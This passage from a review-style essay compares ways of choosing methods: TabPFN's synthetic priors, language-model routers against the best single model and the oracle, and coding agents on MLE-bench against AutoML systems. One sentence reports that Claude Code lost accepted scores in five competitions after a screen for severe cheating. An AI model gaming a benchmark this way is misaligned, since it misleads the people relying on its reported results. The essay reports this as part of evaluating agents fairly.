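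In the example with columns A and B, suppose the program produced the second kind of table 27 times as often as the first. The three labeled rows would still favor column A by nine to one, but overall the second explanation would be three times as likely as the first. The predicted probability of a 1 would fall from 82% to 30%. Which answer is better depends on how often each kind of table occurs in the world, and a model can't learn that from artificial tables, however many it is pretrained on.

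Gaps in the prior have caused failures on particular patterns. Prior Labs found that TabPFN-2.5 handled most wave-like data well but did poorly on very rapid waves. After it changed the formulas in the generating program, TabPFN-3 no longer had the problem. Prior Labs also trained TabPFN-3 on artificial tables whose test rows come later than the training rows or lie outside their range. For TabPFN-3.5, it added more realistic tables with new groups in the test rows, one of the weaknesses BeyondArena had exposed.

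Developers therefore now do part of the selection, comparing priors between versions so that users don't have to compare methods on every table. This is efficient because millions of people can use the result, but it makes BeyondArena a weaker test of later models. A later model may get a high score because it handles grouped data well in general, or because its developers adjusted the prior until it suited the grouped datasets in that benchmark. Pretraining only on artificial data keeps the test tables out of the training data, but it doesn't stop developers from fitting the prior to the benchmark. Testing the model on new datasets would distinguish between these explanations.

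### Any table, but only tables

Whether TabPFN counts as a generalist depends on how one defines a domain. The same weights work for tables on many subjects, which makes it one of the clearest examples of transfer. It relies on patterns that the tables share, not on knowledge of the subjects.

But like the AutoML systems, TabPFN is specialized for a single domain, and someone must turn each problem into a table. Hollmann and colleagues describe it as "only one component in the toolkit of a data scientist". Other kinds of data need extra steps. For example, a separate image network must first convert any photographs in a table into numbers.

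Forecasting only partly belongs to this domain. A wrapper program turns each series into a table by adding columns for the calendar and seasonal patterns, and TabPFN then predicts the future values. On fev-bench, a collection of 100 forecasting tasks, TabPFN-3.5 came sixth of 29 with no special training for forecasting. It scored slightly higher than a version of TabPFN-3 that Prior Labs had adapted to time series. All five models ahead of it were built for forecasting.

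## Can a router beat the best single language model?

A good router can beat the best single language model in its portfolio, but usually by only a few percentage points, and some routers do worse than that model. Routing can help because each model is better at some kinds of question than at others. In *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-Coder, a small model specialized in programming, solved 76% of one set of short programming tasks and 2% of a set of competition mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B, a general model of similar size, solved 55% of the programming tasks and 77% of the mathematics problems. Routers gain mainly by recognizing broad differences like these, and are much worse at predicting which model will succeed on a particular hard question.

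### How a router works

A typical router passes the question through an encoder, a network that turns text into a list of numbers. Questions with similar content get similar lists. The router uses these numbers to predict each model's chance of answering correctly, then sends the question to the model with the highest predicted chance.

Nearest-neighbour routing is the simplest version and works much like ZeroFolio, the selector that reads problem files as plain text. If model A answered seven of the ten most similar training questions correctly and model B answered nine, the router picks B. Other routers train a neural network to make the predictions. Avengers instead sorts the training questions into 64 groups by similarity and sends each new question to the model with the best record in the closest group.

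Some routers choose only between a strong, expensive model and a cheaper one. A cascade such as FrugalGPT sends each query to a cheap model first and calls a stronger one if the first answer looks unreliable.

Routers can also weigh cost. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, rate each model by

rating = (1 − λ) · predicted chance of success − λ · cost

where cost is a fraction of what the most expensive model would charge for the question, and λ runs from 0 (ignore cost) to 1 (ignore accuracy). Suppose the most expensive model has a 90% chance of success, and another has an 80% chance at a tenth of the price. At λ = 0.1, both have a rating of 0.71. The router picks the expensive model when λ is lower and the cheap one when it is higher.

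Like a solver selector, a router learns from a record of past results, so someone has to run every model on every training question. Li and colleagues used about 1,000 hours of graphics processor time to run 20 small models, and spent $2,772, including grading, to run 13 flagship models.

### A few points above the best model

Li and colleagues tested routers on 21 datasets covering mathematics, programming, logic, factual knowledge and several other skills. The 20 small models, with about 7 billion parameters each, answered questions from 15 of the datasets, and the flagship models answered questions from 10. The researchers trained the routers on 70% of the questions and tested them on the other 30%. The table shows average accuracy across datasets.

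| | 20 small models | 13 flagship models |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8% | 53.5% |
| Best single model | 68.0% | 66.0% |
| Best router | 71.9% | 68.6% |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.1% | 69.2% |
| Oracle | 91.6% | 85.7% |

The best router closed 17% of the gap between the single best model and the oracle for small models, and 13% for flagship models. The winning solver selectors in the 2015 and 2017 competitions closed a little over 60% of the equivalent gap for solvers on average.

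Four of the five routers for small models scored between 70.3% and 71.9%, below the 73.1% from using the best model for each dataset. A user who knew which dataset each question came from could therefore have done about as well with a fixed list of one model for each of the 15 datasets. The fifth, RouterDC, scored 61.3%, well below the best single model.

OpenAI's GPT-5 was the best single flagship model. The best router, a cost-aware version of Avengers called Avengers-Pro, was slightly less accurate than GPT-5 on seven of the ten datasets. Its higher average accuracy came from the other three, and mostly from SWE-bench, where models fix faults in real software. GPT-5 solved 17% of the SWE-bench tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and the router each solved 35%. Over the other nine datasets, the router led GPT-5 by an average of less than one point.

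However, Avengers-Pro did more than recognize datasets. On SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, it scored 57.6%, three percentage points higher than any single model, so it must have sent some questions within that dataset to models that suited them.

Other routers scored lower than GPT-5 even though they could have sent it every question. HybridLLM and FrugalGPT, which chose between GPT-5 and the much cheaper Qwen3-235B, scored 57.6% and 59.7%. The router from OpenRouter, a commercial service, chose from the company's own portfolio of models, which included GPT-5. It averaged 49.7% on the nine datasets where it had a score, compared with 65.6% for GPT-5. It cost about 23% less than GPT-5, a small saving for a loss of 16 points.

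Routers have the most trouble with questions that few models can answer. On questions that at most three of the 20 small models got right, Avengers was right 25% of the time. Choosing a model at random would be right at most 15% of the time, so Avengers did better than chance, but only modestly.

### The routing plateau

More sophisticated routers have not solved this problem. Lu and colleagues compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, with portfolios of 9 to 112 models, and gave most methods a choice of six encoders. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points in average accuracy. A trained router called Zooter came first with 77.01%, and nearest-neighbour routing came second with 76.95%. Even the best combination of method and encoder on each benchmark scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle.

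The methods reached similar scores while choosing different models. On one benchmark, some pairs of strong routers picked different models for up to 70% of the questions. Usually this made no difference, because both models were right or both were wrong. In about one disagreement in ten, only one model was right, but each router picked the right one in about half of these cases, so their overall scores stayed close.

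Lu and colleagues think routers mostly learn which models are strong in general. On their nine-model benchmark, they called a question hard if at most three models answered it correctly. Hard questions made up 14% of the total but accounted for 65% of the gap between routers and the oracle. The correct answers to these questions came from many different models, yet the routers kept choosing the generally strongest models about as often as they did on easy questions.

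One possible explanation was a lack of training. The researchers therefore increased the number of training questions from 23,027 to 302,371, used an encoder three times as large, and trained the encoder together with the rest of the router. These changes raised the average accuracy of eight routers by 1.24 points, from 68.1% to 69.4%, which was still 13.3 points below the oracle. Almost all of the gain came from adding data and training the encoder. Nearest-neighbour routing also reached 69.4% with the larger dataset and encoder, although its encoder had no special training. It averaged over the 750 most similar questions, so it relied on fairly broad patterns.

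The plateau also appeared within single subjects. The best router was 6.5 points below the oracle on mathematics questions and 15.6 points below it on reading comprehension and general question answering. A router therefore cannot close the whole gap just by recognizing a question's subject.

These routers see only the question. Lu and colleagues suggest also giving them the beginning of each model's answer, because an attempt may reveal a difficulty that isn't clear from the question's wording. Agents that try a method before committing to it can use this kind of evidence.

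### How luck inflates the oracle

Part of the gap is luck that no router can recover, as in the earlier example of ten models that each had a 10% chance of being right. If five models answer a yes-or-no question by flipping independent coins, the oracle scores

1 − (1/2)⁵ = 97%

while every router averages 50%.

Lu and colleagues checked for this by asking each of their nine models every test question ten times and counting a model as correct on a question if most of its answers to it were right. The oracle's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, so it kept about 93% of its lead over the best router's original score of 68.4%.

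This check filters out most lucky answers from models that are only occasionally right, but not from models that are right about half the time. If five models each have a 20% chance of answering correctly, an oracle based on single answers scores 67%, while one that requires a model to be right in most of ten attempts scores 3%. A coin-flipping model gets at least six of ten answers right 38% of the time, so an oracle over five of them would still score 91% under the stricter rule. The 93% therefore shows that rare lucky answers explain little of the gap, but not that a perfect router could recover the rest.

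Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Martian, a company that sells model routing, tried to remove the inflation directly in *The Capability Frontier*. They define the oracle by each model's true chance of success on each question, which they have to estimate from a limited number of attempts. Using the share of correct attempts as the estimate still inflates the oracle, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If each of the five coin-flipping models makes ten attempts, the best score will average 68%, although every model's true rate is 50%.

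The error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of attempts. Fowler and colleagues ran 21 models ten times per question on 16 benchmarks, measured how the oracle's score changed with the number of attempts, and extrapolated to an unlimited number. They also estimated the oracle with a statistical model of question difficulty and model skill. The usual calculation had overstated the oracle's accuracy by up to 8.7%. After correction, the oracle averaged 88.8%, compared with 82.4% for the best model on each benchmark. They acknowledge that ten attempts are few for such an extrapolation, but the result suggests that models have different strengths on individual questions.

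Running a model repeatedly won't reveal that it is guessing if it makes the same guess every time. Shihab and colleagues tested eight small models, each set to repeat its answers on every run, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The best model scored 60.7% and the oracle scored 91.3%. Eight models that each picked an option at random would produce an oracle score of 90%. The real models clearly knew some of the answers, but a high oracle score on such an exam is weak evidence that they know different things.

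Across four benchmarks, the strongest router that Shihab and colleagues tested recovered 7.5% to 14.4% of the gap between the best model for each benchmark and the oracle. This meant three to eight more correct answers per benchmark, out of 200 or 300 questions. After allowing for the number of models and routers compared, the researchers could not rule out that the best of their main candidates had no advantage.

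They also proved that the best possible router that sees only the question could close anywhere from none to all of the gap, depending on how much the question reveals. The failure of 21 methods is a reason to expect little from another of the same kind, but it does not prove that a much better router is impossible.

### A fixed table instead of a router

If routers gain mostly by recognizing the kind of question, a table that assigns one model to each kind might work as well. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) tested this with 14 models and 294 questions. The questions were in English, Korean and Hindi and covered seven types of task, including mathematics, coding and extracting information from documents. Each model answered every question twice and got credit only if both answers were correct.

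| Method | Correct answers out of 294 |
|---|---|
| Best single model (Claude Opus 5) | 245 |
| Best model for each language | 248 |
| Best model for each task type | 266 |
| Best model for each task type and language | 268 |
| Oracle | 274 |

The oracle answered 29 more questions correctly than the best single model. Choosing a model by task type recovered 21 of those questions, or 72%. Taking language into account as well recovered two more, and five of the remaining six were coding questions. Lee then adjusted the most detailed table to use cheaper models where a one-question advantage did not appear in both runs. The adjusted table answered 262 questions correctly, 17 more than Claude Opus 5, and cost $3.33 per run instead of $7.69.

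The main weakness is that Lee chose the table using the same 294 questions that measured its success. Each combination of task type and language had only 14 questions, so a model could easily score highest by luck. If 14 models each had an 83% chance of answering any question correctly, and their errors were independent, picking the apparent best for each of the 21 combinations would give about 287 correct answers on the questions used for picking, but only 244 on new ones. Real models tend to miss the same questions, which shrinks this effect, but the table's advantage on new questions could still be much less than 17. Choosing by task type alone is somewhat safer because each choice is based on 42 questions.

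The scores were also unstable. Repeating the experiment with identical settings changed 5.4% of the individual results from right to wrong or the reverse. Claude Opus 5 scored 249 in one run and 252 in the other. Gemini 3.7 Flash was one question behind Claude Opus 5 on the main measure, and five different models came first or tied for first across ten ways of scoring. A router that beats "the best model" by one or two points may win because of which model was chosen as the baseline.

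All the questions of each type came from one source, so the experiment also cannot show whether the table reflects skill at that type or only at that source's questions. For example, the best model for mathematics may be good at mathematics in general or only at the style of problem in that collection.

The 72% is also much higher than the share Li and colleagues found. Among their small models, using the best one for each dataset closed only 22% of the gap to the oracle. The difference could be partly because Lee used stronger models and counted only answers that were correct twice, which removed some of the oracle's lucky ones. Fitting and scoring on the same questions would also have raised Lee's share. In both studies, broad categories provide a useful part of the gain, but the claim that they account for most of the gap is based on only 29 questions.

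### Where routing saves money

Saving money is an easier goal for a router than improving accuracy. To save money, a router only has to find questions that a cheaper model can also answer, whereas to beat the best model, it has to find questions that the best model would get wrong and another would get right.

In Li and colleagues' tests, Avengers-Pro matched GPT-5's average accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. RouteLLM, which chose between GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B, was 1.7 points more accurate than GPT-5 and cost 11% less. Much of its saving came from SimpleQA, where Qwen3-235B was both cheaper and more accurate than GPT-5. In Shihab and colleagues' tests of smaller models, cost-aware routers slightly improved accuracy at 62% to 78% of the reference cost.

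A fixed table can save money too. In Lee's final table, Korean coding questions accounted for 88% of the cost because they went to an expensive model, Claude Fable 5. Sending all coding questions to Grok 4.3 instead reduced the total cost from $3.33 to $0.51 per run and gave 259 correct answers, three fewer than before. Unlike the saving, the difference in accuracy is too small to distinguish from random variation between runs.

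The largest advertised savings are not achievable in practice. Fowler and colleagues calculate that an oracle, which always chooses the right model for each question, could match the best model's accuracy at 85% lower cost. A real router will sometimes send a hard question to a cheap model that fails. It also takes some computing time, though running an encoder takes little compared with running a large language model.

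The savings depend on prices and on which models are available, and both change quickly. Someone has to run each new model on the training questions before a router can estimate how well it performs. The flagship models in *LLMRouterBench* date from 2025, so the 31.7% that routing could save with them may not apply to today's models.

### Questions from new datasets

These benchmarks tested routers on new questions from the same datasets as their training data. A router can therefore do well by identifying a question's dataset and choosing the model that did best on it, much as selectors for black-box optimization did with familiar functions.

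A question from a new dataset may resemble its nearest neighbours only in wording. For example, a puzzle about trains could be closest to ordinary arithmetic problems but need a model that is good at logic. The mixed results in *You're Hired* showed that a router may not even beat random choice on unfamiliar tasks. Shihab and colleagues recommend retesting both the router and its portfolio whenever the kind of question changes.

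For a user with many questions of a new kind, testing the models on a sample of them may be simpler than using a router. Li and colleagues spent an average of about 22 cents per question to run and grade all 13 flagship models, so a trial with 200 questions would cost around $45. Chance would typically shift each model's score by about three points. The trial would reveal a difference as large as the one between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench, but it could not reliably separate models only a point or two apart.

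## How well do language-model agents choose methods in unfamiliar domains?

A router picks a model based on the question and does not switch, but an agent built on a language model can try another method when the first fails. The best agents now reach medal standard in 70% to 80% of the machine-learning competitions in MLE-bench, the main benchmark for this skill. The competitions use varied data, including photographs and audio recordings. There is much less evidence about unfamiliar domains. The competitions are public, so the models may have been trained on material about them. On recent problems that both an agent and a conventional AutoML system could handle, the two did about equally well.

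### What an agent can do that a selector cannot

Unlike a typical selector, an agent can read a description of the problem, inspect the data, recall or look up published methods, write new code, run it and change its approach.

The agent in *iML* (Le, Le and colleagues, 2026) first summarizes the task and runs code to examine the data, for example to find missing values. It then writes three kinds of programs: conventional methods such as boosted trees, adaptations of pretrained networks, and new networks designed for the task. If a program crashes, the agent uses the error message to repair it. Finally, it keeps the program that does best on validation data.

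In one competition, the task was to identify plant species from photographs of leaves and a table of leaf measurements. Many people train an image network for this. iML tried several approaches, and a network using only the measurements did better. A selector choosing only among image models could not have picked that network.

Le and colleagues tested their system on 20 past competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, and removed each step in turn to measure what it contributed. The full system produced valid predictions in 90% of the competitions and beat the median human entrant in 80%. Without examining the data, it beat the median in only 30%, and without repairs, it produced valid predictions in only 40%. Much of its success therefore came from looking at the data and running code, not only from what the language model had learned in training.

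Some agents also have an explicit rule for what to try next. Pro² Agent, which Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*, introduce, lists the problems that may be limiting performance, along with possible solutions and its confidence in each. It first tests the solution with the highest

priority = confidence in the solution / (1 + number of earlier attempts on the same problem)

A solution with a confidence of 0.8 has a priority of 0.2 if the agent has already attempted the problem three times. The agent would try a solution with a confidence of 0.5 before it if that solution were for a problem the agent hadn't attempted. The agent changes one thing per test where possible. If the improvement reaches a target set beforehand, the agent keeps the change and raises its confidence in the solution. Otherwise it undoes the change and lowers its confidence.

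### MLE-bench

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, selected 75 past Kaggle competitions, including ones on language, images and signal processing. An agent receives the description and the data, and has to submit predictions for test cases whose answers it cannot see. The benchmark then compares its score with the human leaderboard and awards medals by Kaggle's rules:

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
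|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% |

In a competition with 2,000 teams, for example, an agent must place 200th or better to earn bronze and 14th or better to earn gold. The main measure is the share of competitions in which an agent earns any medal. Agents have an advantage over the human teams because many of the competitions took place before today's methods existed.

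The best system in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview model with AIDE, earned medals in 16.9% of competitions. AIDE is a program built for Kaggle competitions that repeatedly prompts a model to improve its solution. GPT-4o earned medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE, but in only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose programs, which often stopped early. The table compares the 2024 result with some of the best from 2026. The A10, A100 and H100 are graphics processors, listed from slowest to fastest.

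| System | Language model | Hardware and time per competition | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE (2024) | o1-preview | One A10, 24 hours | 16.9% |
| AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | One A100, 24 hours | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | One A100, 24 hours | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | One A100, 48 hours | 76.0% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | Up to eight H100 jobs at once, 24 to 36 hours | 73.3% |
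| Praxist | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Up to eight H100 jobs at once, 24 to 36 hours | 80.0% |

Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) reported the last two results in *Praxist*. They developed the Praxist system and ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, for comparison. Praxist runs groups of agents in parallel and passes what they learn to the next group. Its language model cost about $41 per competition, compared with $512 for Claude Code.

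Praxist's lead in medals is less certain than its lower cost. For each competition, its developers report the highest-scoring official attempt that passed an integrity check, much as Orcetra, the small AutoML program, picked its best candidate by test score. Extra attempts can help a lot. In 2024, o1-preview's medal rate doubled to 34.1% when it had eight attempts at each competition. Praxist also leads by only five medals, and Claude Code had no accepted score in five competitions after a screen for severe cheating. Each system ran only once, while o1-preview's repeated runs in 2024 typically differed from their average by about four percentage points.

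Chen and colleagues call Pro² Agent's 76.0% the highest rate reported on the full benchmark. Their comparison does not list Praxist and leaves out systems that used feedback from the test data.

Medals are also a coarse measure. *MLE-World* (2026) cites a competition in which 150 teams share a perfect score, so an entry scoring 0.99996 out of 1 earns no medal. In one of the paper's comparisons, AIDE won gold twice as often as a modified version, but the modified version produced valid predictions more often and ranked about 10 percentiles higher on the leaderboard on average. Medal counts can therefore make an agent that does reasonably well everywhere look worse than one that sometimes excels and often fails.

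### How unfamiliar are the competitions?

MLE-bench's rules forbid agents from viewing solutions online, and a program compares their code with the 50 most relevant public solutions. The comparison catches copied code, but a language model's training data may include the winners' explanations, so an agent could recall which method worked instead of choosing one itself.

*Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) describes an agent that stores skills from its earlier work. On MLE-bench Lite, the 22 easiest MLE-bench competitions, the agent won medals in 77.3% after building up its skills but only 40.9% from a cold start. This suggests that experience can matter a lot, although the first figure comes from a campaign with several phases, so some of the gain may be due to extra attempts. A user with a new kind of problem would see performance closer to the cold start.

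Developers have tried to limit exposure in other ways. The training tasks for *MLExpert* (2026), a model trained to do machine-learning work, exclude any that overlap with MLE-bench but include other Kaggle-style tasks, so the model has practiced the same kind of work. In *Towards Adaptive ML Benchmarks*, Jia, Qian and colleagues (2025) built a 150-task benchmark and added only competitions from 2023 or later. This cutoff is less effective for newer models, since a model trained in 2026 may have read about a competition from 2023. Jia, Qian and colleagues also point out that 36 of MLE-bench's 75 tasks involve classifying images or text, while few involve finding objects in images, and areas such as online shopping recommendations are missing.

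Agents using the same language model can perform very differently depending on how they choose their approach, so familiarity cannot be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues compared three versions of their system on MLE-bench Lite. One started coding immediately, another searched for relevant methods first, and the full version worked out what made the task difficult before searching for methods that addressed those difficulties.

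| | Medal rate of first complete solution | Medal rate after five solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Codes immediately | 12.1% | 30.3% |
| Searches for methods first | 28.8% | 36.4% |
| Diagnoses the problem, then searches | 57.6% | 66.7% |

The full version's first solution did better than the best of five solutions from either alternative. This is some of the strongest evidence that agents benefit from choosing methods well. But the searches covered the web, which has discussions of these competitions, so the advantage might be smaller on a problem nobody has written about.

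Many of the leading agents handle many kinds of data, but they are also specialized, because their developers designed them for machine-learning tasks that are scored automatically. In *MLExpert*'s tests, the small language model Nex-N2.5-mini won medals in 47.0% of the Lite competitions when it ran in a program designed for such work and 36.4% when it ran in Claude Code. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports 81.8% for its own system on the same competitions and 68.2% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5.

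An agent with a better language model can outperform a more specialized agent with weaker ones. PostTrainBench tests whether agents can improve small language models through further training. Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 averaged 41.8 points, while the more specialized Pro² Agent, using weaker models, averaged 30.7. The comparison is only approximate because Pro² Agent had 24 hours on an A100 and Claude Code had 10 hours on a faster H100. Both were well below the 51.1 points scored by the versions that the small models' developers trained.

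### Unequal budgets

Published medal rates reflect differences in computing power and time as well as skill. Extending Pro² Agent's time from 24 to 48 hours added four medals. An agent called MARS scored 56.0% with one A100, and a version called MARS+ scored 62.7% with two H100s. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that, counting the best of three runs, its agent had won medals in 35 of the 75 competitions after four hours and 54 by the end. Someone who needs an answer in an afternoon would therefore see much weaker results than the published rates.

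Running an agent also means paying for a language model, which a conventional AutoML system doesn't use. A fair comparison would therefore spend the same amount on additional computing for the AutoML system, but most published comparisons match only the time limit.

### Agents and AutoML on the same data

Le and colleagues compared iML with AutoGluon and three other agents on 16 Kaggle competitions, which they date to between 2021 and 2025. Each system had five hours per competition, and all the agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers scaled the results from 0 to 1, with 0 for failing to produce valid predictions. iML averaged 0.54 and AutoGluon 0.39.

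The entire difference comes from five competitions in which AutoGluon scored zero:

| | AutoGluon | iML |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all 16 competitions | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Average over the 5 in which AutoGluon scored zero | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| Average over the other 11 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

On the other 11, iML did better in six, AutoGluon did better in four, and they tied in one. iML's advantage was therefore that it could handle more kinds of problems, such as finding objects in images or using photographs, text and a table to predict how soon a pet will be adopted, and not that it chose or built better models for problems AutoGluon could handle. That range may matter more to a user than a slightly better score. But a skilled person could perhaps have prepared some of the five problems for AutoGluon, for example by splitting a task with many labels into several simpler ones.

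Across 20 of the MLE-bench Lite competitions, iML earned medals in 45% and AutoGluon in 40%, a difference of one competition. iML beat the median entrant much more often than AutoGluon did, in 80% of the competitions compared with 55%.

The comparison also included MLZero, an agent that uses AutoGluon to build its models. It averaged 0.19 on the 16 competitions, half of what AutoGluon scored on its own. It never beat AutoGluon, and it scored zero in four competitions where AutoGluon succeeded. An agent with a good specialized tool can still do badly if it makes mistakes in preparing the data or runs out of time.

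On tabular data, agents have been more useful for adding methods than for choosing among them. In *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning*, Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues (2026) had an agent repeatedly edit and test a neural network, keeping each change that helped. With 50 trials on each of four datasets, this cost $20 to $50 per dataset and gave results 0.1% worse than a conventional search over the network's usual settings.

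In the next experiment, the agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, wrote alternative versions of each part of the network, such as how it prepares columns or adjusts its weights. It did this once, for about $10, without seeing any of the datasets. A conventional search then chose the best combination of parts for each dataset. On the same four datasets, this performed 1.3% better than searching over the usual settings.

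The best combination was different on each of the 18 datasets that Sergazinov and colleagues examined, so choosing for each dataset mattered. They think the first agent did worse because it kept returning to a narrow set of ideas and tested them one at a time. On a larger collection of 45 datasets, AutoGluon with only conventional models beat every individual type of model, including the agent-written ones. Adding some agent-written models to its portfolio improved its results further. AutoGluon used them on 43 of the datasets and gave them an average of 54% of the weight.

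*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) came closest to comparing methods with equal resources. Each method had 24 hours of training time, in five-minute trials, to improve the training of a small language model. The researchers repeated each experiment three times and measured how many bits the trained model needed to encode each byte of text, where fewer is better.

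| Method | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Agent choosing values for 14 settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 |
| Random choice of the 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent editing the training code (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9814 |
| Agent editing the training code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 |
| Best conventional search over the 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Conventional search combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

The agent restricted to a fixed menu of settings did worse than random choice. An agent free to rewrite code did better, and with Claude Opus 4.6 it roughly tied with the best conventional search. The comparison slightly favored the agents because it did not count the language models' response time. The task, training a small language model, was also thoroughly familiar to these models.

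The language models were poor at keeping track of earlier trials. Two of the methods based on Qwen3.5-27B received the full history, yet 48% and 61% of their trials ran out of memory, compared with 56% for random choice and 11% for the best conventional search.

The best method, Centaur, combines both approaches. A conventional optimizer proposes settings, and in 30% of trials a language model is shown the proposal and the optimizer's internal calculations and can substitute its own settings. Even with a language model of only 0.8 billion parameters, Centaur did slightly better on average than every conventional method. These experiments used models from early 2026, and stronger models may not have all of the same weaknesses.

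### Replacing specialized tools or directing them

MLE-bench's rules forbid an agent from writing predictions itself, so it has to train or run a separate model that makes them. High scores therefore do not show that language models have replaced specialized methods. The same success could be credited to the general agent or to the image networks and boosted trees it used.

Rezaee (2026) bases *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of 186 papers, on this distinction. The papers cover nine kinds of data: tables, graphs (networks of linked items), time series, images, chemistry, computer code, databases of linked facts, three-dimensional point clouds and protein structures. In some systems, the language model does the specialized computation itself from a text description of the data. In others, it writes a program or calls a tool that does the computation. A third group uses a separate network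 to process the data, with or without a language model.

Rezaee finds that language models that do the computation themselves can compete with specialized architectures when there are very few training examples, on some symbolic tasks and on databases of facts with text descriptions. But he finds no evidence that they can replace those architectures in general. In direct tests, he traces apparent ties to one side having more information, the model having seen the benchmark before, or computation outside the language model.

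Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems, and the much smaller systems that remained did as well or better. Fatemi and colleagues described the same graphs to a language model in different ways, and its accuracy changed by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points depending on the task. A network designed for graphs doesn't depend on how the graph is described because it works with the links directly.

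Rezaee screened the papers alone, which makes the selection less reliable. In a check against a second rater, agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The check also suggested that his screening rule would keep about 94% of relevant papers. He based his conclusion mainly on 43 primary studies, which he assessed for bias. The conclusion applies to language models used in place of specialized computation and does not establish how well they choose specialized tools.

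The factoring records of September 2026 are a clear example of directing and adapting tools. RSA challenge numbers are products of two large primes, published to test how large a number people can factor. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026) reports that the record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. Eric Lu of Cognition used the company's coding agent, Devin, to reach 862 bits on September 3, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to reach 896 bits on September 19.

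In both cases, the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, then ran it on idle machines. A selector could have picked the right factoring program but could not have rewritten it for different hardware. The agents still depended on that program and the mathematics behind it. The records don't show how much the agents contributed, since nobody compared them with engineers who had the same machines but no agents.

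### Inventing methods

An agent can also search for a new algorithm instead of adapting an existing tool. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does this by having language models rewrite programs and keeping the versions that score well. AutoModSAT has a narrower scope and uses a language model to generate new search rules for a SAT solver. Ferreira and colleagues say AlphaEvolve could in principle be used on their training task, but they tested only methods designed for choosing settings.

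Praxist's developers tested it on five engineering problems outside Kaggle. One was to land a simulated rocket, starting from a controller that succeeded in 4% of cases. Praxist produced a controller that succeeded in all 12,288 test cases, while Weco, another automatic code optimizer, reached 17%. Another problem was to revise factory schedules after disruptions. An existing neural network produced schedules 1.38% shorter than those of a simple rule. Praxist raised that advantage to 3.38% by changing how the system estimates times and repairs its plans, without retraining the network.

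The specialist kept some advantages in a third case, controlling the magnetic field of a fusion reactor. Praxist's controller had a higher overall survival score than a specialized controller based on the reactor's own control system, but the specialized controller completed more runs and did better on the benchmark's original measure.

These problems are probably less familiar to language models than Kaggle competitions. But Li and colleagues say the case studies are not standardized comparisons, and the two rocket optimizers were not matched on language model or computing time. The improvement in factory schedules comes from a fixed set of 50 cases, so it might be smaller on new ones.

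All these agents rely on an automatic score to decide which changes to keep. In this respect they resemble Levin's search through all possible programs, but they use the language model's knowledge to try promising programs first. That knowledge makes the search feasible, but an agent may lack it in an unfamiliar domain.

### The missing experiment

None of the comparisons described here separates an agent's skill at choosing methods from the quality of its tools while also using unfamiliar domains and equal resources. Ferreira and colleagues matched training time but used only one, familiar task. Le and colleagues compared different systems, so they could not measure how much specialized tools would help the same agent. Rezaee proposes a controlled experiment, but it would measure the remaining gap between language models and architectures designed for a particular structure.

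A suitable experiment would compare four arrangements on the same problems:

| Arrangement | Tools | Who or what chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | General programming tools only | The agent |
| Agent with tools | The same, plus a set of specialized systems | The agent |
| Agent with assigned tool | The same as above | Chance picks the specialized system, and the agent applies it |
| Fixed portfolio | The same specialized systems | A preset rule based on validation results |

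If the agent does better with tools than alone, specialized systems are still useful to it. If it also does better when it chooses its tools than when it is assigned one, it gains from choosing well. If it beats the fixed portfolio, that would show the agent is worth using, although the gain could come from preparing data or rewriting tools instead of choosing among them. If the agent did as well alone as with tools, that would be the strongest evidence that a general system can do without specialized ones.

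An equal-cost comparison would have to count language-model calls, failed runs and all computing time. If the agent spends $41 on model calls, the fixed portfolio should get $41 more for computing. Each domain also needs human setup, such as converting data to the format a tool expects, and the researchers would have to give every arrangement the same help. They should report failures separately from the quality of valid answers, because the comparison between iML and AutoGluon changes so much when the five failures are excluded.

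Finding domains that are new to the agent is harder. Fresh data is not enough if the problem has the same form as those in hundreds of published competitions. The researchers would need unpublished problems from fields with their own kinds of data and methods, and would have to block web searches for solutions.

The experiment would also have to be larger than MLE-bench. If the agent with tools truly does better than the fixed portfolio on 60% of problems, researchers would need about 190 independent problems to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level. If it does better on 70%, they would need about 50. Problems from the same domain are not fully independent, since one suitable tool can win on all of them, so 190 problems from three domains would still provide little evidence about a fourth.

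## Will general agents outcompete collections of specialized tools?

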